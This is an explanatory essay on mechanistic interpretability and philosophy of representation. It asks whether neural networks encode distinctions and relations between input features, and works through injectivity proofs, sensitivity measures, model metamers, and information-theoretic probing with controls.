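# Whether neural network representations encode distinctions and relations between input features

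## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many small calculations. Its designers choose the form of those calculations, and a training procedure then sets the numbers in them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people therefore specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Its subject is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal states and computations of trained networks. Researchers often report that a network "represents" something about its input, such as the colour of an object or the order of two dates. Whether they are right depends partly on experiments and partly on what representing involves, which philosophers have long disputed.

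Suppose a small network sorts pictures without ever making a mistake. Each picture shows a red or blue square or circle, and the network outputs one of four labels. Its perfect accuracy leaves three questions open.

A system shows *differential response* when it goes into different states for different inputs. A neural network that labels a red square and a blue square differently must do this. A thermometer also does it on a warm day and a cold day, but this gives little reason to credit it with telling the days apart. Telling inputs apart, or *discrimination*, is a stronger notion that requires the difference to be available to the system itself.

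*Does the network represent how the values of one feature are related?* If the pictures also included orange squares, a network could label every colour correctly even if its internal states for red and orange were no more alike than its states for red and blue. It would then not represent that orange is more like red than like blue. The same question applies to the order of sizes, since one square can be larger than another.

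*Does it represent how the features or objects within one picture are related?* A picture of a red square beside a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as one of a blue square beside a red circle, so a network that represented only which colours and shapes were present could not tell the two pictures apart. It would also have to represent which colour goes with which shape, which researchers call *binding*. Having the same colour is also a relation between two shapes. In 1988, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a related objection to neural networks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, they argued that anyone who can learn to prefer a red cube to a green square can also learn to prefer a green cube to a red square, and that networks do not explain why.

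A good score on one question does not guarantee a good score on the others. The network with four labels has never processed a picture with two shapes, so its perfect score is not evidence for or against binding.

### Inside a network

A neural network is made of *units*, or neurons, each of which holds a single number, its activation value. A *layer* is a group of units that compute in parallel. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. In symbols, unit $j$ takes the value $a_j = f(\sum_i w_{ji} a_i)$, where the $a_i$ are the incoming values and the $w_{ji}$ are the weights. A common training method, backpropagation, starts with random weights. For each training example, the program compares the network's output with the desired output and shifts every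 weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the two closer. It repeats this many times.

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a layer with $n$ units defines an $n$-dimensional space in which each activation vector is a point. The points for two inputs can therefore be close together or far apart. A *direction* in this space is a fixed proportion in which the units' activations change together, and it may involve one unit or many.

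The *dot product* of two vectors is what you get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results: $(3, 1) \cdot (1, -1) = 3 - 1 = 2$. It gives a measure of how far a point lies along a direction. Here is an invented layer with only two units:

| Picture | Activation vector | Dot product with (1, −1) | Dot product with (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| Blue square | (1, 3) | −2 | 4 |
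| Red circle | (6, 4) | 2 | 10 |
| Blue circle | (4, 6) | −2 | 10 |

No cut-off on either unit alone separates red from blue. On the first unit, for example, the values from low to high go blue, red, blue, red. The direction (1, −1) separates the colours perfectly, and (1, 1) separates the shapes. A researcher can work this out on paper, but the network may or may not use these directions. A unit's weighted sum is a dot product, so a unit in the next layer with weights of 1 and −1 would compute exactly the number that gives the colour. If the next layer has no such unit, a researcher could still find the colour, but it would not affect the output in this way.

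Large language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own initial vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every layer as adding its output to these vectors. The *residual stream* is the running total of a token's initial vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

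Two kinds of component add to the stream. An *attention head* moves information from one token's stream to another's. For each token it computes three vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted average of the value vectors. If the query for "it" has a large dot product with the key for "dog", the head copies a lot of information from the stream of "dog" into the stream of "it". A *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP, is a small network that computes weighted sums and applies a simple function to them. It works on each token's stream separately, so it can combine facts about two different words only after an attention head has brought them into the same stream. At the end, the transformer converts the stream into a score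 for every possible next token.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network and for something in its input. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a post titled *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In an influential 2020 paper on vision networks, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that features "are connected by weights", which makes a feature part of the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are features of dogs. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for things like the colour red or a dog snout, but in places it identifies features with directions in activation space.

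Philosophers of mind commonly distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its *content*, which is what that state represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the streets is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this distinction also separates research on what a network represents, say dogs or merely fluffy things, from research on which neurons or directions do the representing.

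Recent papers still use the word "feature" in different senses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace of the space of internal states, and requires further evidence to show whether a given subspace means anything. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data that a layer encodes. The paper calls the direction that encodes the pattern a "feature vector" and the strength with which the pattern is present a "feature activation". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also uses "feature" only for what a state represents.

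From here on, *feature* means a property of an input, such as its colour, its shape or the size of a number in it. A *vehicle* is the internal state or pattern that a researcher takes to stand for a feature, such as a neuron, a direction, or a distance between two activation vectors. In the invented layer above, redness is a feature, and the direction (1, −1) is at most a candidate vehicle for it.

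### What representing a feature takes

In machine learning, people often use "representation" for any activation vector between input and output. Every network represents its input in this sense, so the claim that one does is trivial. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that this broad usage turns the representational theory of mind into a theory of whatever is "causally relevant to the processing". In the narrower philosophical sense, saying that a system represents a feature explains something about how it performs a task.

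Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, took three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and restated them for language models:

- *Information*: the network's internal states carry information about the feature.
- *Use*: the network uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for an internal state to stand for a feature that the input does not have.

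Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat all three conditions (information, use and misrepresentation) as requirements of mainstream theories. Harding more cautiously calls them building blocks for a theory, because philosophers specify them differently. Yetman keeps versions of information and use but drops misrepresentation. Each condition has its own tests, and a network can pass the test for information without passing the test for use.

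The conditions concern one feature at a time, and whether a network represents relations between features is a further question. In the invented layer, the red square lies about 2.8 units from the blue square and about 4.2 from the red circle. These distances are facts about the vehicles, and they do not by themselves show that the network represents the two squares as more alike than the two red shapes. No test on a single vehicle can settle whether the distances also represent a relation between the pictures.

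Many philosophers allow that relations can represent. Nicholas Shea holds that representations stand in exploitable relations to the world, including correlation and structural correspondence. A state correlates with a feature when the two tend to occur together. In a *structural correspondence*, relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances in a city. Such correspondences are very easy to find, so Williams argues that one grounds representation only if the system exploits it in a way that explains its success at some task. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory holds that a relation between vehicles in a network represents a relation between things only where some operation in the network acts on that relation. His main example is the dot products inside an attention head.

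### Why the answer matters

Suppose two networks have correctly answered every input tested so far. One has stored its answers like a look-up table, and the other computes them from states that represent the relevant features. The difference shows on new inputs. As Yetman notes, a multiplication table from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12, whereas a system that represents numbers and has a procedure for combining them should do better.

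One of Yetman's cases is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a language model on move sequences from the board game Othello without giving it the rules. They then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree and tested it on games drawn from the whole tree. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time, about as often as the model trained without the gap, which a plain look-up table could not have done. Yetman does not call such results proof of representation, and rightly, because they show that the network did more than retrieve stored answers but do not identify the vehicle that made this possible.

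Claims about representation can also help explain errors. Harding imagines a language model that has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation can be tested, because if it is correct, other words that can be either nouns or verbs should cause similar errors, and changing the model's internal state to represent "waltzes" as a noun should correct its judgment.

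The last prediction concerns an intervention, a change that a researcher makes to an internal state while the network runs. Such predictions matter to anyone who hopes to control a model by editing its states, but they are easy to overstate. Joshi and colleagues consider a model that refuses harmful requests. If its activations at some layer correlate with refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but needs more evidence to say that the model represents refusal there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the effect will survive a new jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. Joshi and colleagues cite published cases of both problems. Some directions predicted a property accurately, but pushing activations along them did not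 reliably change behaviour. Some circuits, or groups of components, seemed to control a behaviour on the test set but proved brittle when the inputs changed.

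## Telling two inputs apart

The network that labels red and blue squares and circles gives different outputs for a red square and a blue one. Whether this counts as telling them apart depends on the definition, and those given by philosophers and psychologists vary greatly in strength. The weakest requires only that the network go into different states. A stronger one requires a difference large enough for something to read reliably. The philosopher Tyler Burge looks for responses that stay the same when only irrelevant things change. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that discriminating two things means coming to know that they are distinct.

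### Different states for different inputs

Language models almost always pass the weakest test, which is to represent different inputs differently. This is surprising because their components can give different inputs the same output. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero, for example, turns both −1 and −5 into 0. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the linear transformations, normalisation and attention inside a transformer can also merge different inputs in this way. Yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a whole transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different activation vectors for the last token in the final layer, from which the model predicts the next token. Mathematicians call a mapping with this property *injective*.

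The proof treats the squared distance between any two prompts' vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, a strong kind of smoothness, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*. A line on a dartboard has measure zero because it has no area, so a random dart has no chance of landing exactly on it. Therefore, if one setting of the weights gives the two prompts different vectors, nearly all settings do. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting. If the prompts end in different tokens, the weights can pass the last token's initial vector straight through. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy a differing token to the end. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so random starting weights give them all different vectors with probability one. Training preserves this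 because a training step can distort the space of weights but cannot flatten a region with volume onto a set that has none.

The theorem's proof does not cover networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because that function has a kink. Anyone can also force a failure by giving two tokens the same initial vector. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several trained models and compared about 5 billion pairs of vectors. They counted a pair as a collision if the distance between the vectors was below 0.000001, and they found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together and added every token in the vocabulary to each in turn. They compared more than 343 billion pairs this way and again found no collisions.

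But the theorem holds even for random weights, before any training. An untrained model that produces gibberish still goes into a different state for every prompt, so passing this test cannot show that a network has learned to tell anything apart. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a method fails to recover something about the prompt from these states, the cause is not missing information. That is a fair conclusion about what someone could recover in principle, but it doesn't establish which of the differences the model uses.

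### Differences large enough to read

Psychologists who study perception measure how well an observer could tell two kinds of stimulus apart from a noisy internal signal. If the signal has mean $\mu_1$ for one kind, mean $\mu_2$ for the other and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for both, the sensitivity is

$$d' = \frac{\mu_2 - \mu_1}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose a unit's activation averages 2 for blue squares and 3 for red ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each. Then $d'$ is (3 − 2)/0.5 = 2. If the activations are normally distributed and the two colours are equally common, the best rule is to answer "red" above 2.5, which is one standard deviation from each mean. This rule is right about 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 instead, $d'$ falls to 0.5 and the best rule is right only about 60% of the time, even though the means are the same.

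In people, the spread $\sigma$ comes partly from random activity in the nervous system. A trained network has no such activity, so it should produce the same numbers each time it runs on the same picture. Then $\sigma$ is zero, and any difference makes $d'$ infinite. To apply the measure, a researcher has to decide what to treat as noise.

Rounding could make the states of two different inputs identical, since computers store numbers with limited precision. Von Strauss (2025) proved in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that if the closest two states are a distance $m$ apart, moving every state by less than $m/2$ cannot merge any of them. He then rounded the last-token states of several language models, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. No two states merged at 8 bits per number (256 possible values), but at 4 bits (16 values), 1,713 pairs merged in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,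 mostly in the later layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no merged states at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the states.

Rounding can erase the difference between two inputs even without deliberate coarsening. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They proved that the final states for the two become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, if information about position fades with distance. This is consistent with injectivity, because the gap between the states can stay above zero at every length and still become too small for the computer to store. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the states for strings of repeated ones came close to that limit at about 50 digits. Once the stored states are identical, the model has to respond to both sequences in the same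 way.

For a feature such as colour, $\sigma$ can be the spread across inputs that share the feature. Rounding error is unsuitable because it leaves out the many other ways in which red pictures differ from one another. In the invented two-unit layer from the previous section, the first unit takes the values 3 and 6 for the red shapes and 1 and 4 for the blue ones. The means are 4.5 and 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so $d'$ is about 1.3. Along the direction (1, −1), however, both red shapes have the value 2 and both blue shapes −2, so the spread is zero and $d'$ is infinite. Sensitivity therefore depends on the direction along which the layer is read, as well as on the layer itself.

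*TIDE* (2026) reports that when two sentences differ in a single token, their states in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model stay close together through almost all layers. If the differing token is a numeral, they stay close even at the last layer. A small distance is a problem only if the states also vary a lot for other reasons, or if the next layer is insensitive to the direction in which they differ.

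A language model usually picks its next token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity theorem to these probabilities, so two different prompts almost surely produce different probabilities. But if the probability of "yes" is 0.50 after one prompt and 0.51 after the other, a single answer reveals almost nothing about which prompt the model received.

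On this second account, a claim that a network discriminates between inputs is incomplete unless it specifies a reader. For the difference to be available to the network itself, the reader must be a later part of the network. Researchers often use a probe instead, which is a separate model trained to predict the feature. A successful probe shows only that some reader could tell the inputs apart.

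### Responses that stay the same

A sheet of white paper reflects much less light in the shade than in the sun, but it looks white in both. The ability to perceive a property as the same while sensory stimulation varies is called *perceptual constancy*. Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), uses it to separate perception from mere registration of what reaches the senses. A light meter, which would give a different reading in each condition, only registers the light, whereas someone who sees the paper as white in both perceives something about the paper.

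Under this account, a network's response must stay constant across some changes in the input and differ across others. A network that outputs "red" for every picture is constant but perceives nothing. The injectivity theorem rules out constancy in a language model's whole final state, so a researcher has to look for it in part of the state or in the output. In the invented layer, for example, the dot product with (1, −1) stays at 2 when a red square becomes a red circle. A serious test would also vary the lighting, so that the pixels of a dimly lit red square were closer to those of a brightly lit brown square than to those of a brightly lit red square. A network that only averaged the pixel values would fail this test.

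### Knowing that two things differ

In *Where Did It Come From?*, Williamson (2022) revisits the account of discrimination in his 1990 book *Identity and Discrimination*. On that account, someone discriminates two rods in length by coming to know that their lengths differ. The rods are indiscriminable in length if the available information leaves open that they are equally long. Reasonable belief is not enough for discrimination, because someone can reasonably believe that two equally long rods differ in length, but nobody can discriminate them in length. By the same standard, a network that outputs "different" for two copies of one picture has not discriminated them.

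Indiscriminability, unlike sameness of length, is not *transitive*. If one rod is as long as a second and the second is as long as a third, the first is as long as the third. But suppose three rods produce internal states of 0, 0.7 and 1.4 in an observer who notices a difference only when two states are more than 1 apart. The observer cannot tell the first rod from the second or the second from the third, since the states in each pair differ by 0.7, but can tell the first from the third, since their states differ by 1.4. For all the observer can tell from neighbouring pairs, the second rod might be as long as either of the others, but it cannot be as long as both, because the first and third are visibly different.

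The philosopher Delia Graff has argued that colour indiscriminability is transitive after all, and Pelling discusses her arguments in *Conceptualism and The (Supposed) Non-Transitivity of Colour Indiscriminability*. If she is right, a fixed threshold is a poor model of how people compare colours.

A network that assigns labels classifies each input separately rather than comparing pairs. With a cut-off at 1, it would give the states 0 and 0.7 one label and 1.4 another, although 0.7 is equally far from both. Having the same label is transitive, so the puzzle about the rods does not arise. But the labels depend on where the network draws its boundary, and are weak evidence of how small a difference it could detect if it compared two inputs.

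Discrimination also depends on how things are presented. An observer who sees only the first two rods cannot tell them apart. If the third rod is also visible, the observer can notice that it matches the second but not the first, and infer that the first two differ. Williamson makes the related point that two qualities of experience can be indiscriminable when one pair of experiences presents them and discriminable when another pair does.

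A language model may also miss a difference between inputs under one prompt but respond to it under another. Barbero and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a long string of ones that ended in a zero. When the string reached about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better on the same strings when the prompt hinted that the last digit was not necessarily a 1. The merging of states found in Gemma may explain these errors, but this is not established because the researchers did not examine Gemini's internal states.

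### The parrot that says "red"

Knowing that two apples differ in colour seems to take some grasp of colour. Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), hold that grasping a concept requires being able to use it in inferences. A parrot that has learned to say "red" whenever it sees something red may sort red things from others as reliably as a person does. Brandom calls this a reliable differential responsive disposition, and notes that iron has one too, since it rusts in wet surroundings and not in dry ones. On this view neither the parrot nor the iron has a concept, because their responses have no inferential relations to anything else they do. A person who calls an apple red is committed to its being coloured, cannot consistently add that it is green all over, and may give its colour as a reason for thinking it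 ripe.

The standard objection is that this requirement is too strict. Infants and many animals cannot give reasons, but they see shapes, distances and colours, and vision scientists explain how by attributing perceptual representations to them. Burge argues that philosophers in this tradition confuse the conditions for perceiving something with the conditions for reasoning about it. Separating the two resolves part of the disagreement, since Brandom agrees that the parrot responds differently to red things and denies only that it applies a concept.

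The network with four labels clearly fails Brandom's test, because it does nothing further with its labels. It could still represent colour, since the conditions from the previous section (information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation) do not require a system to draw inferences from one concept to another. A language model is a harder case for Brandom, because after "red" it can produce "coloured" and withhold "green". Whether those transitions amount to inference is a dispute about reasoning that experiments on discrimination will not resolve.

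### Separate runs contain no comparison

A network can respond differently to two inputs without comparing them. Suppose its layer holds (3, 1) when it processes the red square, and then (1, 3) when it processes the blue square. The second run uses the same weights as the first and keeps nothing else from it. A researcher who has recorded both vectors can subtract the second from the first to get (2, −2), but no unit in the network ever holds that difference. Similarly, only someone who writes down the thermometer's readings can find out which day was warmer.

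To represent the difference between two inputs $x$ and $y$, a network must have a state that depends on both. Responding differently to each is not enough. The network can have such a state only if it receives both inputs in one run or stores something from the first run for use in the second. Networks that receive two objects in one input can meet this condition, so experiments on sameness and difference use them.

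Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the states a model produced at every token position in one layer. For each position, it tries candidate tokens, runs the model on them and checks which one reproduces the recorded state. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. The algorithm, not the model, compares states across runs to identify the prompt.

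The network labels red and blue squares differently because training adjusted its weights on examples of both, so the finished weights reflect how the two differ. Someone might therefore object that the comparison took place during training. But the weights are the same for every input, so they cannot indicate that the present picture differs from an earlier one.

### Where people and networks disagree

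Experiments have found pairs of inputs that people easily tell apart but networks represent almost identically. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, recorded a network's activations at one stage in response to a natural image. Keeping the network's weights fixed, they then adjusted the pixels of a random noise image step by step until its activations at that stage nearly matched the recorded ones. They call the result a *model metamer*, after the term for physically different lights that look the same to people. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of randomly paired images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original.

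People then sorted the original images and the metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The first experiment tested five standard vision networks with 22 people, and the second tested five networks with more training data with 21 people. Metamers from early stages were still fairly recognisable. People did little better than guessing on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise, but the networks recognised these metamers as well as the originals. The result was similar for two speech networks, when 20 people had to identify the spoken word from 793 options.

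The weakest account of discrimination wrongly implies that the network tells a metamer from its original. The network's states for the two images match closely but not exactly, and at earlier stages they can differ a great deal. Yet the later stages process the two images as if they were the same. The network's constancy is excessive, because it ignores changes that greatly affect what people see. Feather and colleagues tested recognition and did not ask people whether two images were the same, but anyone who cannot recognise a noisy pattern as a dog can tell it from a photograph of one.

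Much of this excess seems peculiar to individual networks. How well other networks recognised a metamer closely predicted how well people did, and often neither could recognise it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) attributes these peculiarities to training data and network design. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to networks that process linked data points, notes that adversarial training helped most in the original study but did not close the gap with people.

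Adversarial training prepares a network for the opposite failure. An *adversarial example* is an input with a change that people cannot see but that alters the network's decision. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, gives the best-known case. A network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers added a pattern too faint for people to see, the network labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

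Such a small change can have a large effect because its effects on many pixels add up. Imagine a unit that sums 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel value shifts by only 0.007, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the unit's total rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007 = 10.5. The network is more discriminating than a person in the sense of differential response, but it has failed in Burge's sense because its response changed when the animal did not. Feather and colleagues found that a network's resistance to adversarial examples did not track how recognisable its metamers were, so the two failures are at least partly separate.

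In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) measured directly which changes to an image people miss. They used an adversarially trained network to choose how to alter each image, and adjusted the size of the change based on people's answers. On each trial, a participant saw the original and altered images in random order, each for a fifth of a second, then saw one of them again and had to say which it was. People were less sensitive to changes in features from the network's early layers than from its late layers. Kamao and colleagues conclude that human vision and the network are less well aligned in early processing. Feather and colleagues had found the clearest mismatch at late stages, but they asked people to name images built up from noise, whereas the *MAME* task measures whether people notice small changes to a natural image. The *MAME* task also requires people to remember the first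 two images and compare the third with them, which a network cannot do if it processes each image on a separate run.

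## Carrying information about a feature

A network can enter a different state for every picture without having any state that goes with redness in particular. Harding's information condition concerns this link between a state and a feature. Philosophers often start from Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske’s Knowledge and the Flow of Information* gives his definition: a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ if the probability that $s$ is $F$ is 1 given $r$ and the background knowledge $k$, but less than 1 given $k$ alone.

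In the invented two-unit layer, a vector whose dot product with (1, −1) is 2 carries the information that the picture is red, provided that the picture is one of the four in the table. If the possible pictures also included a purple square that produced the same value, the vector would no longer carry that information. The information a vector carries therefore depends on the range of possible inputs.

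Dretske also required more of a signal than that it occur only when the feature is present. According to his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal's content is the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. Suppose every red shape in a collection of pictures happened to be a square. A state that responded only to redness would then occur only when a square was present, but it would not depend on shape.

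Suppes, in *Probability and information*, objected to Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1. Under that requirement, a single misleading picture would be enough to stop a state from carrying information about a condition. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a weaker version, on which a state carries information about a condition if it raises the condition's probability. Suppose red and blue pictures are equally common, and a unit switches on for 90% of the red ones and 10% of the blue ones. When the unit is on, the probability that the picture is red rises from 0.5 to 0.9, which satisfies the weaker version but not Dretske's. But a rise to 0.501 would also satisfy the weaker version, so it needs a measure of how much information a state carries.

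### Information in bits

Information theory provides one. The *entropy* of a feature $Z$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z).$$

If red and blue are equally common, the entropy of colour is 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after observing the activation vector $h$. The *mutual information* is the difference between the two, $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$.

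Suppose a probe uses the layer to classify pictures as red or blue, and misclassifies 10% of those of each colour. After either output, the remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, so the probe has recovered only about 0.53 bits out of 1, despite being right 90% of the time. With 1% errors, it would recover 0.92 bits.

The layer must hold at least 0.53 bits of information about the feature, and may hold more that the probe failed to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) derives this kind of lower bound from the probe's *cross-entropy*, which is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct value. The bound is loose when the probe's probabilities are poor. If the probe above gave 99% probability to every answer it chose, its cross-entropy would be 0.68 bits,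 and the lower bound would fall to 0.32 bits.

Harding uses this bound to turn the condition into a test, under which a layer carries information about a feature if someone can train a probe whose cross-entropy on new inputs falls below a chosen threshold. Shea requires that the correlation behind exploitable information not be a coincidence, and Harding argues that success on new inputs shows this. But new inputs can rule out a coincidence only if it doesn't also hold in them. If the red shapes are squares in both the training and test pictures, a probe for colour may be detecting shape.

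### Why mutual information is too weak

Processing an input $X$ with any function $t$ cannot increase its mutual information with a feature $Z$. This is the *data processing inequality*, $I(Z; t(X)) \le I(Z; X)$. Since a network computes its states from the input alone, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a language model's vectors cannot contain more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. The vectors also cannot contain less if different sentences always produce different vectors, which is almost certain by the injectivity theorem.

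By this measure, an untrained model carries as much information about any feature of a sentence as a trained one. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that if every sentence is given its own arbitrary number, the number has the same mutual information with any feature as the vectors of BERT, a language model from 2018. Neuroscientists call a version of this problem "decoding from the retina". *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that a decoder might identify from the retina which object someone is looking at, but this would not mean that the retina recognises objects.

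### What a given reader can extract

Mutual information assumes unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the original text, so the encrypted and original versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But people and practical programs can predict the topic far more easily from the original.

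Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a class $\mathcal{V}$ of readers, such as all linear ones:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h).$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h)$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that readers in the class can reach with access to $h$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Z)$ is the lowest they can reach without it. Later papers call the difference, $H_{\mathcal V}(Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z \mid h)$, *usable information*. It equals mutual information if the class contains every possible function.

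Suppose a layer has one unit for the left of two shapes and one for the right. Each unit is 1 if its shape is red and 0 if it is blue, and all four combinations are equally common. The two values determine whether the colours match, so together they have 1 bit of mutual information with that feature. But a linear reader can only add up weighted values, and no choice of weights puts the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) on one side of a cut-off and those for (0, 1) and (1, 0) on the other. Its best prediction is always 50% for each answer, so the layer has 0 bits of usable information about the feature for a linear reader. If a unit in the next layer is 1 exactly when the colours match, a linear reader of that layer can extract practically the whole bit.

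Computation can therefore create usable information, although it can never add mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adopts usable information as its measure because it captures what later models could use. However, every result depends on the class of models allowed to read the representation.

### Training a linear probe

Researchers most often choose linear readers. To train a linear probe for colour, a researcher goes through these steps:

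1. Collect pictures and label each one with its colour.
2. Run the network on every picture, without changing its weights, and record the activation vector at one layer.
3. Set some of the vectors aside for testing.
4. Give the probe a list of weights and a constant for each colour. The probe scores a colour by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that colour's weights and adding the constant. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.
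5. Adjust the probe's weights to lower its cross-entropy on the training vectors, and then measure its performance on the vectors set aside.

In the invented layer, the probe's weights are (1, −1) for red and (0, 0) for blue. A red shape therefore gets a score of 2 for red and 0 for blue, which the probe converts into an 88% probability of red. Doubling the weights raises this probability to 98%.

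A good result on the test vectors is still ambiguous, because the probe may have memorised the answers, the feature may have been readable before the network was trained, or the layer may have passed on a feature that was already easy to read from its input. Researchers have a control for each possibility.

### Controls for probes

Many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can memorise its usual tag. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily probes do this. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word occurred. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

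The test used the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because this larger probe could learn almost any tags, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed accuracy on the real tags (97.2%) but reduced accuracy on the random ones to 80.6%.

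Barez and colleagues' 2026 review still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) includes one for part-of-speech tagging. But selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe. To produce a word's random tag, the probe has to identify the word from its vector, which is easier in some layers than in others. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest this is because the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so this accuracy does not depend on the probe alone.

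Networks with random weights also serve as a control for the real task. A researcher trains the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, and if it does equally well, training did not make the feature readable. A probe can easily succeed on an untrained network. For example, suppose the layer with the two colour units, $a$ for the left shape and $b$ for the right, also has a unit $u$ with the random weights 0.8 and −0.4 that replaces negative sums with zero. For the colours (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), $u$ is 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.4. The sum $1 + 3a - b - 5u$ is then 1 when the colours match and 0 when they differ. A linear probe could therefore detect matching colours perfectly, although nobody had trained the network to compare them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that randomly initialised networks make broad families of functions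 of the input linearly readable in this way.

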